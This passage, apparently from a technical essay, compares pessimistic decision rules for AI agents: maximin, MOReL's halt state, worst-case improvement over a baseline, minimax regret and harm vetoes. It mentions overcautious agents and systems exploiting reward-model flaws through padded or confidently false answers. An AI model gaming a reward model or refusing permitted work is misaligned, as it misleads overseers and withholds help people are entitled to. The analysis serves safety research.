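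Heger also suggested ignoring results less likely than some cutoff. An agent that ignored anything rarer than one in 1,000 would again take the action that loses 100 points once in 10,000 tries. García and Fernández consider the rule without a cutoff too restrictive in general, for much the same reason as Harsanyi.

### Keeping to the record

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment records, and can't experiment. It has to judge actions that the record hardly covers. If it simply chooses the action with the highest estimated value, it will tend to choose one that looks good by luck, because an average of only a few results can easily be misleading. Underestimates do less damage, since they only make the agent pass over an action.

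*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proposes a remedy: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." According to the paper, this removes overestimates but adds underestimates. The paper's algorithms have a setting that ranges from no pessimism to full pessimism.

Suppose doctors have recorded the results of a drug on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows illustrative averages, with a standard 95 per cent range for what the true average could be. (The range extends $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$ on each side of the recorded average, where $n$ is the number of cases, but can't go beyond 0 or 1.)

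| Treatment | Recorded cases | Recorded average | Possible true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 400 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Double dose | 4 | 0.90 | 0.22 to 1 |
| New drug | 0 | None | 0 to 1 |

The hypothesis set contains every combination of values in the last column. The range is narrow for the usual dose and wide for the others, so the worst cases are 0.53, 0.22 and 0, and a maximin agent gives the usual dose. In offline learning, the agent therefore defaults to whatever people usually did in similar situations, which may be forceful. If the doctors had given the double dose 400 times and the usual dose four times, with the same averages, the agent would double the dose.

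*Why so pessimistic?* similarly criticizes the most successful offline methods of its time, which kept the agent to the kinds of action in its data. The paper describes this as assuming that any other action may lead to the worst possible outcome, which it calls overly pessimistic. It proposes estimating how uncertain each action's value is and using the lower end of the range, as in the table.

### MOReL and its end state

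*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) applied pessimism to a learned model of the world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats it as the canonical method of its type. *MOReL* works in four steps.

1. The agent learns a model from the record that predicts what follows each action in each situation.
2. A detector labels each pair of situation and action "known" if it can guarantee that the model's prediction is accurate to within a margin $\alpha$, and "unknown" otherwise.
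3. The agent alters the model so that every unknown pair leads to an end state called HALT, where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step for ever.
4. It looks for the best policy in the altered model, and uses that policy in the real world.

In practice, nobody can check a prediction against the true world in advance. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the agent instead trains several models on the same data and compares their predictions. If any two predictions for a state-action pair differ by more than a threshold, the agent treats that state-action pair as unknown.

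If recorded behaviour earns 0.6 per step, $\kappa$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, repeating that behaviour is worth 60. An unknown action is worth at most about −98, because it earns one ordinary reward and then −1 at every later step. The agent can still do better than the people who produced the record, for example by combining the first half of one recorded route with the second half of another. Some earlier methods kept the agent's actions close to the recorded ones, and Kidambi and colleagues thought this could be overly conservative.

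They proved that no policy looks much better in the altered model than it really is. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa$ equals $R_{\max}$ and the agent knows how episodes start, the altered model overstates a policy's value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

This needs very accurate predictions. With $R_{\max}=1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, even a margin of 0.001 allows an overstatement of almost 20 points, when the highest possible total is 100.

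They also limited what the agent loses by avoiding the unknown. Let $T$ be the step at which the truly best policy would first take an unknown action. Even with perfect predictions about known actions, the agent may fall short of that policy by up to

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\!\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

With the same figures, the limit is 73 points if the best policy takes its first unknown action at step 100, and 1.3 points if it does so at step 500. A pessimistic agent can therefore lose many points if the best policy takes an unknown action early.

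On standard benchmarks, *MOReL* achieved the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with five for the best earlier algorithm. Pessimism made the algorithm perform better as well as act more cautiously, because a planner without it would have exploited errors in the model. But the tests measured reward, and an algorithm can score well on average even if it sometimes fails disastrously.

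### Why the end state has to be bad enough

*MOReL* doesn't explicitly take a minimum over hypotheses, but its altered model amounts to one. The implied set allows any outcome for an unknown action, including the worst, but assumes the model is roughly right about known actions. It therefore includes, for every unknown action, a hypothesis that the action leads to catastrophe. It has no hypothesis like the deadline copy for the greenhouse valve, in which a familiar action suddenly becomes disastrous.

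When the recorded behaviour earned low rewards, the agent's choice can depend on the value of the end state. Suppose every familiar action loses 2 points per step, for a total of −200. If $\kappa$ is 1, an unknown action is worth about −100, so the agent chooses the unknown action. Kidambi and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by giving the end state the lowest possible reward, so that familiar behaviour can at worst tie with the unknown, as it does for Cohen and Hutter's agent.

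*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method that is equivalent to planning in a model like *MOReL*'s, except that an unknown action ends the episode, with zero reward afterwards. If ordinary rewards are positive, zero is a penalty and the agent keeps to familiar actions. But if the rewards for familiar actions add up to −50, ending the episode is better, and it follows from the definition that a planner would seek out unknown actions unless designers first shifted the rewards above zero.

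Pessimism of this kind can influence behaviour more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave offline algorithms wrong rewards, such as zero for everything or the exact negative of the true reward. On many benchmark datasets, the algorithms still learned safe policies that performed well by the true reward. Algorithms that learn by experimenting are known for being much more sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

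*MOReL*'s end state suggests how this could happen. If every reward is zero, repeating recorded behaviour is worth 0 and an unknown action is worth −99. If the rewards are reversed, recorded behaviour that truly earned 0.6 per step appears to be worth −60, which is still better than an unknown action. Either way, the agent keeps doing roughly what competent people did. If the record also contained plenty of incompetent behaviour, reversed rewards would presumably lead the agent to copy that instead, so its restraint would depend on who produced the record.

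Researchers still haven't settled how much pessimism is enough. In *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues observed that safety methods for agents that learn by experimenting often make the agents' policies overly conservative. Their own method makes an agent more or less conservative depending on how uncertain it is about danger. It responds to the problem Gaskett found, though it doesn't use maximin over hypotheses.

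### When all the models share an error

An agent can also be pessimistic about what people value. A *reward model* learns to predict how people would rate an AI system's outputs, so that designers can train the system without asking a person to rate each one. If the reward model has flaws, training will push the system towards outputs that exploit them. One response, which Ebtekar and Cohen credit to Coste and colleagues, is to train several reward models and maximise their lowest score. The hypothesis set then contains one account of human values for each model.

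The scores in the table are invented. An AI system chooses among four answers to a question, and three reward models rate each answer out of 10.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Padded with a phrase that A overrates | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| False but confident | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A system trained with model A alone would choose the padded answer. Using the lowest score from the three models prevents this, because models B and C don't share A's flaw. But all three learned from raters who mistook confidence for accuracy, so the system still chooses the false answer. Adding one model trained on ratings by people who had checked the facts could help, if it scored the false answer below 6, but adding ten more trained on the same ratings wouldn't.

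The same weakness affects *MOReL*'s detector. Several models trained on the same record may agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent will then treat the action as known. *Why so pessimistic?* notes in its full title that the models' independence matters. As with the reporters guarding the diamond, the detector can catch an error only if at least one model doesn't share it.

Worst-case scoring doesn't always favour the most reserved answer either. "I don't know" scores 5 under every model, so it is a constant act, and another answer must score above 5 under all of them to beat it. Suppose designers add a model whose raters hated unhelpful replies, and that model scores "I don't know" at 1 and the padded answer at 4. If those are the only two answers available, the system switches from "I don't know" to the padded answer.

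### The infra-Bayesian trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they tested it on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. They first confirmed that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when it has only one set of ordinary credences.

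In the first test of pessimism, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, and an opponent may be setting them, so the agent can't learn them. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. At worst, it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while a Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 could lose 0.5. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the comparison mainly shows how much the Bayesian agent's performance depends on its prior.

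The second test bears more directly on restraint. The agent chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and has to learn which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary credences about which arm gives rewards more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The researchers compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent always chooses the arm with the higher expected value, while a Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if it were true.

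The table gives the share of runs with a catastrophe, and the median regret, measured here against an agent that knew the true world.

| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Its credence in a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
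| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

Pessimism made the infra-Bayesian agent much more restrained than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected a safe world, but no more restrained than one that correctly expected a risky world. When nearly all the worlds were safe, restraint lost more reward than it saved. Choosing the lower-reward arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points per step, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose that arm 99 times. The catastrophes it avoided would have lost an average of only 15 points per run, based on one 1,000-point catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs.

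The infra-Bayesian agent also had an advantage, since one Bayesian agent gave the risky world a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure was 99 per cent, while the infra-Bayesian agent's set always contained the true world. The trap experiment therefore doesn't test the case that motivates infra-Bayesianism, in which none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the situation.

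The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent chose optimally, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had no uncertainty to be pessimistic about.

### A default that might be disastrous

In the trap experiment, the lower-paying arm is worth 0.3 in both safe and risky worlds. This makes it a safe default, which a maximin agent is bound to favour once it has identified the arm. The views about pessimism differ on cases where the default leads to disaster under some hypothesis, and no published experiment seems to have tested a learning agent in such a case.

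The nearest case is *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), which studies when a hospital should move patients to intensive care before their condition becomes critical. The default is to leave them on the ward. The hypothesis set contains all the plausible rates at which patients improve or deteriorate, and the researchers used records of almost 300,000 patients. They showed that the best policy is to transfer everyone above a certain severity score, and that the worst-case policy has a lower threshold than the ordinary one, so pessimism leads to more intervention.

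A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a transfer always loses 3 points, and a patient who deteriorates on the ward loses 50. The hospital should transfer patients whose chance of deteriorating is above 6 per cent. If each estimate could be 2 percentage points too low, a hospital that prepares for the worst transfers everyone whose estimated chance is above 4 per cent. Staying on the ward has an uncertain result, while the transfer is a constant act.

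Researchers calculated this policy, though, so it isn't the behaviour of an agent that learned on its own. Early transfer is also a familiar treatment with a limited downside, so the study doesn't show what a pessimistic agent does when the only alternative to a dangerous default is untried.

Adding one hypothesis to the trap experiment would be enough to test a default that might fail. The experiment's regret figures imply a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent chooses the trapped arm. The table gives the expected value of a single choice, and its last row shows the added hypothesis.

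| Hypothesis | Higher-paying arm | Lower-paying arm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe world | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Trap on the higher-paying arm | −9.3 | 0.3 |
| Trap on the lower-paying arm | 0.7 | −9.7 |

With the first two rows, maximin chooses the lower-paying arm. With all three, the worst cases are −9.3 and −9.7, so an agent that must commit to one arm switches to the higher-paying one. Aryal and colleagues' agent can also choose at random, and on a single choice it would do best to pick each arm half the time, which raises the worst case to −4.5. Experience might not change its behaviour quickly, because 100 choices of a trapped arm have a 37 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe.

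## Should designers restrict the hypotheses or change the decision rule?

A cutoff on credence can exclude hypotheses in which waiting is dangerous as easily as those in which acting is. Designers could instead leave the hypothesis set alone and change how the agent uses it. The growers' council example offers a simple test of this approach. Per island, inaction and the wasp are worth 50 and 60 under Normal, 50 and 10 under Backfire, 0 and 20 under Unchecked threat, and 50 and −20 under Disastrous intervention. The council started with Normal and added the others in that order, and the maximin choice reversed each time.

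### Measuring options against the default

Suppose the council scores each option by how much better it is than the default $d$ in the worst case:

$$I(a)=\min_{h\in H}\,[EU_h(a)-EU_h(d)]$$

The wasp's difference from inaction is +10 under Normal, −40 under Backfire, +20 under Unchecked threat and −70 under Disastrous intervention. Inaction always scores 0. When Normal is the only hypothesis, the wasp scores +10, so the council releases it. Adding Backfire lowers the wasp's score to −40, so the council waits. The council still waits after the other two are added, because Unchecked threat leaves the score at −40 and Disastrous intervention lowers it to −70.

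The default scores 0 over any set of hypotheses, because its difference from itself is always 0. As under maximin, adding a hypothesis can't raise any option's score. So if no option scores above 0 over the current set, none will over a larger one, and an agent that keeps to the default in a tie still won't intervene.

A constant default gives a maximin agent this same guarantee. Subtracting the default's value under each hypothesis turns the default into a constant act, even if inaction leads to catastrophe under some hypotheses. If the default was already constant, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking of acts, so the rule makes the same choices as maximin.

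The council also can't hedge by releasing the wasp on a few islands. Releasing it on a share $q$ of them multiplies every difference by $q$, so the worst difference is still negative.

The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that already has a reason to leave the default. Suppose that under every hypothesis, a mild intervention is 5 points better than the default and a drastic one is 4 points better. Then a new hypothesis is added, under which the mild intervention is only 1 point better and the drastic one is 50 points better. The worst-case gain is now 1 for the mild intervention and 4 for the drastic one, so the agent switches to the drastic one, though it is still better than the default under every hypothesis.

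### Learning to improve on a baseline

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) applies this rule to reinforcement learning. The default is a *baseline policy*, such as the one a company or hospital already uses. The agent estimates a model from data and bounds the error in its predictions for each action in each situation. The hypothesis set contains every model within those bounds. If the true world is in the set, the agent's new policy performs at least as well as the baseline.

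A common alternative is to accept a new policy only if its worst case is better than the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a better policy. The new policy earns 11 under one hypothesis and −9 under the other, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 point under both hypotheses, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The test compares the two policies under different hypotheses, although only one hypothesis can be true.

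Finding the best policy under the new rule is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. It is much easier if the results of the baseline's actions are certain, because maximin then gives the same answer. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the baseline's actions and uncertain for all others. They expect this to be reasonable when the data come from running the baseline. In effect, the approximation restricts the hypothesis set and keeps maximin.

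The approximation was tested on a simulated website and on trading electricity with a battery. With little data, an agent that simply trusted its model could do much worse than the baseline. The approximation reliably improved on the baseline in the website test and did best in most cases with the battery. It departed from the baseline only where the model was good.

Later work allowed the baseline to differ from the policy that produced the data. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five squares. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives a reward of 1. The data come from a policy that always went left, while the baseline always goes right. Ordinary pessimistic methods learn to go left because they have no data about the right. The paper's agent goes right because,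 under some model that fits the data, the baseline does much better than any policy that stays on the left.

This agent keeps to its baseline but doesn't avoid novelty. If the baseline would enter a dangerous area that the data don't cover, the agent may follow it there. The proof shows only that the agent won't do worse than the baseline.

In medicine or public policy, the rule can work separately for each group of people. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers data in which hidden differences between treated and untreated people may distort a treatment's apparent effect. In its analysis, the best unrestricted policy keeps the existing decision for any group whose range of possible effects includes zero.

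### Bewley's status quo

The economist Truman Bewley had proposed a similar rule in 1986, in a paper that later appeared in a journal as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002). In his rule, a person leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected value under every distribution in a set. Bewley called this attachment to the status quo *inertia*.

Bewley's rule gives the council the same answers as worst-case improvement, because both require the wasp to be better than inaction in every row. If several alternatives pass this test, worst-case improvement selects the one with the largest guaranteed gain, while Bewley's rule may leave the choice open.

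Bewley wanted to explain why people often turn down investments that are hard to evaluate and may not insure against a loss whose probability is unclear. He noted that people who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule would be "very apt to buy insurance". For example, suppose a fire would cost a homeowner $200,000, the yearly chance of one is between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, and insurance costs $600. The expected loss without insurance is between $200 and $1,000. A homeowner who follows maximin and cares only about expected money buys insurance, because $600 is less than $1,000. Under Bewley's rule, a homeowner without insurance doesn't buy it, and one whose policy renews automatically doesn't cancel it, because either change might raise their expected costs.

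Bewley called inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. He found it hard to say what the status quo is for someone who plans a whole life in advance. In one version, the status quo is the plan the person had before encountering an alternative to which they had given no probability. In a looser version, people make approximate plans and abandon them only for an improvement.

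The first version may not help an agent that considers every world a computer can run, because such an agent may never meet an alternative it had completely ruled out. Its designers would have to specify the status quo and decide whether an accepted change becomes the new status quo, as it does in that version of Bewley's theory. If it does, an agent offered two improvements, neither better than the other under every hypothesis, may keep whichever it received first.

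### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available under the same hypothesis. An option's *regret* is the amount by which it falls short, and the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$R(a)=\max_{h\in H}\left[\max_b EU_h(b)-EU_h(a)\right]$$

The table adds a fifth hypothesis, Collapse, under which inaction is worth −100 and the wasp 20.

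| Hypothesis added | Inaction's regret | Wasp's regret | Largest so far, inaction | Largest so far, wasp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Intervene |
| Backfire | 0 | 40 | 10 | 40 | Wait |
| Unchecked threat | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | Wait |
| Disastrous intervention | 0 | 70 | 20 | 70 | Wait |
| Collapse | 120 | 0 | 120 | 70 | Intervene |

Adding Unchecked threat changed the maximin council's choice, but it doesn't change this council's, because the wasp beats the default by only 20 points under that hypothesis and does worse by 40 under Backfire. Adding Collapse does change the choice, whether it comes after the third hypothesis or the fourth. With two options, a new hypothesis makes the agent leave the default exactly when the intervention's advantage under that hypothesis exceeds its largest disadvantage under any other. Another hypothesis, under which the wasp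 did worse than the default by more than 120 points, would reverse the choice again.

Regret therefore depends on how much good an intervention would do. If inaction scored 15 and the wasp 90 under the third hypothesis, the council would intervene. If they scored 9 and 11, it would wait. Maximin gives the opposite answer in both cases. But if the council can divide the islands, it doesn't wait even with the original Unchecked threat as the third hypothesis, because releasing the wasp on two of the six islands reduces the largest regret from 20 to 13.3.

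The three rules are closely related. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, an earlier version of the work on arbitrary baselines, express them all as

$$\max_a\min_{h\in H}\,[EU_h(a)-c_h]$$

$c_h$ is 0 for maximin, the value of the default under $h$ for worst-case improvement, and the value of the best option under $h$ for minimax regret. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that regret differs from improvement over a fixed baseline because its comparison policy changes with the hypothesis.

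As a result, discovering another option can change a minimax-regret agent's choice, even if the agent doesn't take the new option. Suppose the council has the first three hypotheses and learns of a pesticide worth −20 under Normal, −20 under Backfire and 50 under Unchecked threat. Inaction's largest regret rises from 20 to 50, the wasp's stays at 40, and the pesticide's is 80, so the council now releases the wasp instead of doing nothing. Maximin and worst-case improvement would give the same choices as before.

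According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), researchers have recognised this weakness since Savage's original paper. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, calls it a convincing argument against minimax regret as a criterion of rational choice. Because of this weakness, designers of an AI agent that invents its own plans would have to consider the plans it rejects as well as its hypotheses.

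### Vetoing actions that might cause harm

Another approach is to let the agent choose by any rule, then veto an action if a credible hypothesis predicts too much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to do this when nobody knows which hypothesis, or *theory*, is true.

If observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the system can look for the theory with the highest product of credence and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory $\tau^*$ has the highest credence, so any theory with a higher product must predict a higher probability of harm. The probability predicted by the selected theory is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

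An agent's actions affect what it observes, so this assumption often fails. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by credence. They keep a theory if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined credence of itself and every theory ranked above it. Call the resulting set $M^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the initial credence in the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

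$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in M^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

for every action at every step. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the reason is that credence in the true theory seldom falls far below its starting value. If that credence starts at one in 100 and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, $\alpha$ must be below one in 10,000.

In the greenhouse example, the four world-models had credences of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose that opening the valve never kills the plants under the first two, kills them 30 per cent of the time under the leak, and always kills them under ruin. Suppose also that the system rejects any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm under any remaining model. With $\alpha=0.2$, only the first two models remain, and the system allows the valve to be opened. With $\alpha=0.1$, the leak also remains, because its credence of 0.10 is about 10.5 per cent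 of the top three models' combined 0.95, and the system rejects opening the valve.

A veto leads to restraint only if inaction is acceptable. Suppose the growers define harm as a harvest worth 0 or less, and the system keeps every hypothesis they add. It allows the wasp under the first three hypotheses but vetoes it once they add Disastrous intervention, and no later hypothesis can lift the veto. But inaction causes harm under Unchecked threat. If the system checks only interventions, the growers wait and may lose the harvest. If it also checks inaction, it rejects both options, and someone has to decide what to do.

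Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a setting where refusal was safe. An agent chose among ten slot machines, each of which exploded if its reward exceeded a threshold. The best machine was therefore the most dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of exploding at each use. If the system vetoed every machine, the episode ended and the agent survived.

When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the system rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died early with little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the system rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging the predicted harm over all the theories. However, the test favored averaging, because the agent's initial credences matched the way the researchers generated the problems. A test in which those credences were badly wrong would better show whether using the worst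 case adds protection beyond averaging.

They list limiting overcaution as their first open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, and they leave open how to define harm.

### What each rule costs

Rules that protect the default can prevent a rescue. If inaction scored −10,000 under Collapse instead of −100, a council using worst-case improvement would still wait, because the wasp is worse than inaction under Backfire. The council would reject an action that saves 10,000 points under one hypothesis if it loses a single point under another. Harsanyi's main complaint about maximin therefore applies here too, except that an unlikely danger can only count against leaving the default.

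If a very large hypothesis set includes a disaster for every departure from the baseline, as Cohen and Hutter's set nearly does, no departure beats the baseline under every hypothesis. The agent then does what the baseline does, so designers gain nothing from its ability to learn. Minimax regret avoids complete paralysis, but with a large enough set, its choice depends on which extreme hypothesis gives one option the largest advantage over another.

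An agent that protects a default policy is also only as safe as that policy. Xie and colleagues proved that worst-case improvement can't improve on a policy that is best under even one hypothesis in the set. One such policy is that of an optimist, who plans for the most favourable hypothesis. If designers make that policy the baseline, the agent can keep it no matter how many hypotheses predict disaster.

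The choice of rule and default can matter a lot in the intensive-care example. With the same losses as before, a hospital that knew the true chances would transfer patients whose chance was above 6 per cent. Now suppose each estimate could be 2 percentage points too high as well as too low.

| Rule | Estimated chance above which patients go to intensive care |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 4% |
| Minimax regret | 6% |
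| Worst-case improvement, with the ward as default | 8% |
| Worst-case improvement, with intensive care as default | 4% |

If the ward is the default, the hospital moves a patient to intensive care only when that is better even at the lowest plausible risk. If intensive care is the default, it moves a patient to the ward only when that is better even at the highest plausible risk. Patients with estimates between 4 and 8 per cent stay in the default unit.

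### The case for keeping maximin

Maximin doesn't require designers to specify a default, and a maximin agent's choice doesn't change when it learns of an option that it rejects. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes maximin as a precautionary rule that agrees with unanimity wherever unanimity can rank the options. A maximin agent therefore never keeps the default when another option is better under every hypothesis. Maximin is also useful if the default might be disastrous, because maximizing the worst-case improvement over the default doesn't guarantee how good the result itself will be.

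Designers may also be able to get restraint by learning more about the default. Suppose the growers establish that the pest can't destroy the harvest. They can then remove the Unchecked threat hypothesis, which makes inaction worth 50 under every remaining hypothesis, so a maximin agent waits for the same reason as one using worst-case improvement. If a later study finds a threat, they can restore the hypothesis, and the agent can respond to the threat.

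The growers shouldn't assume that inaction is worth 50 and leave the other values unchanged. Suppose they could also set traps worth 51, 51, 10 and 51 under the four original hypotheses. Traps are better than inaction under each hypothesis, so maximin, minimax regret and worst-case improvement all choose them. But if the growers replace inaction's value under Unchecked threat with 50, the worst case is 10 for traps and 50 for inaction, so maximin rejects traps even though they are always an improvement. Petrik and colleagues' approximation could make a similar mistake if its model of the baseline were wrong.

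Xie and colleagues argue that nobody can call one of these rules better in general, because each is best at providing its own guarantee. That seems right, but designers still must decide which guarantee they need. If an agent keeps generating hypotheses that nobody can inspect, restricting the set is unreliable, since one overlooked hypothesis can trigger a drastic intervention. Worst-case improvement is then safer, provided the baseline is acceptable and someone else can act in an emergency. In a narrow domain where engineers understand how the default can fail, maximin can protect people from those failures too, and the engineers can check the hypotheses that would make it act.
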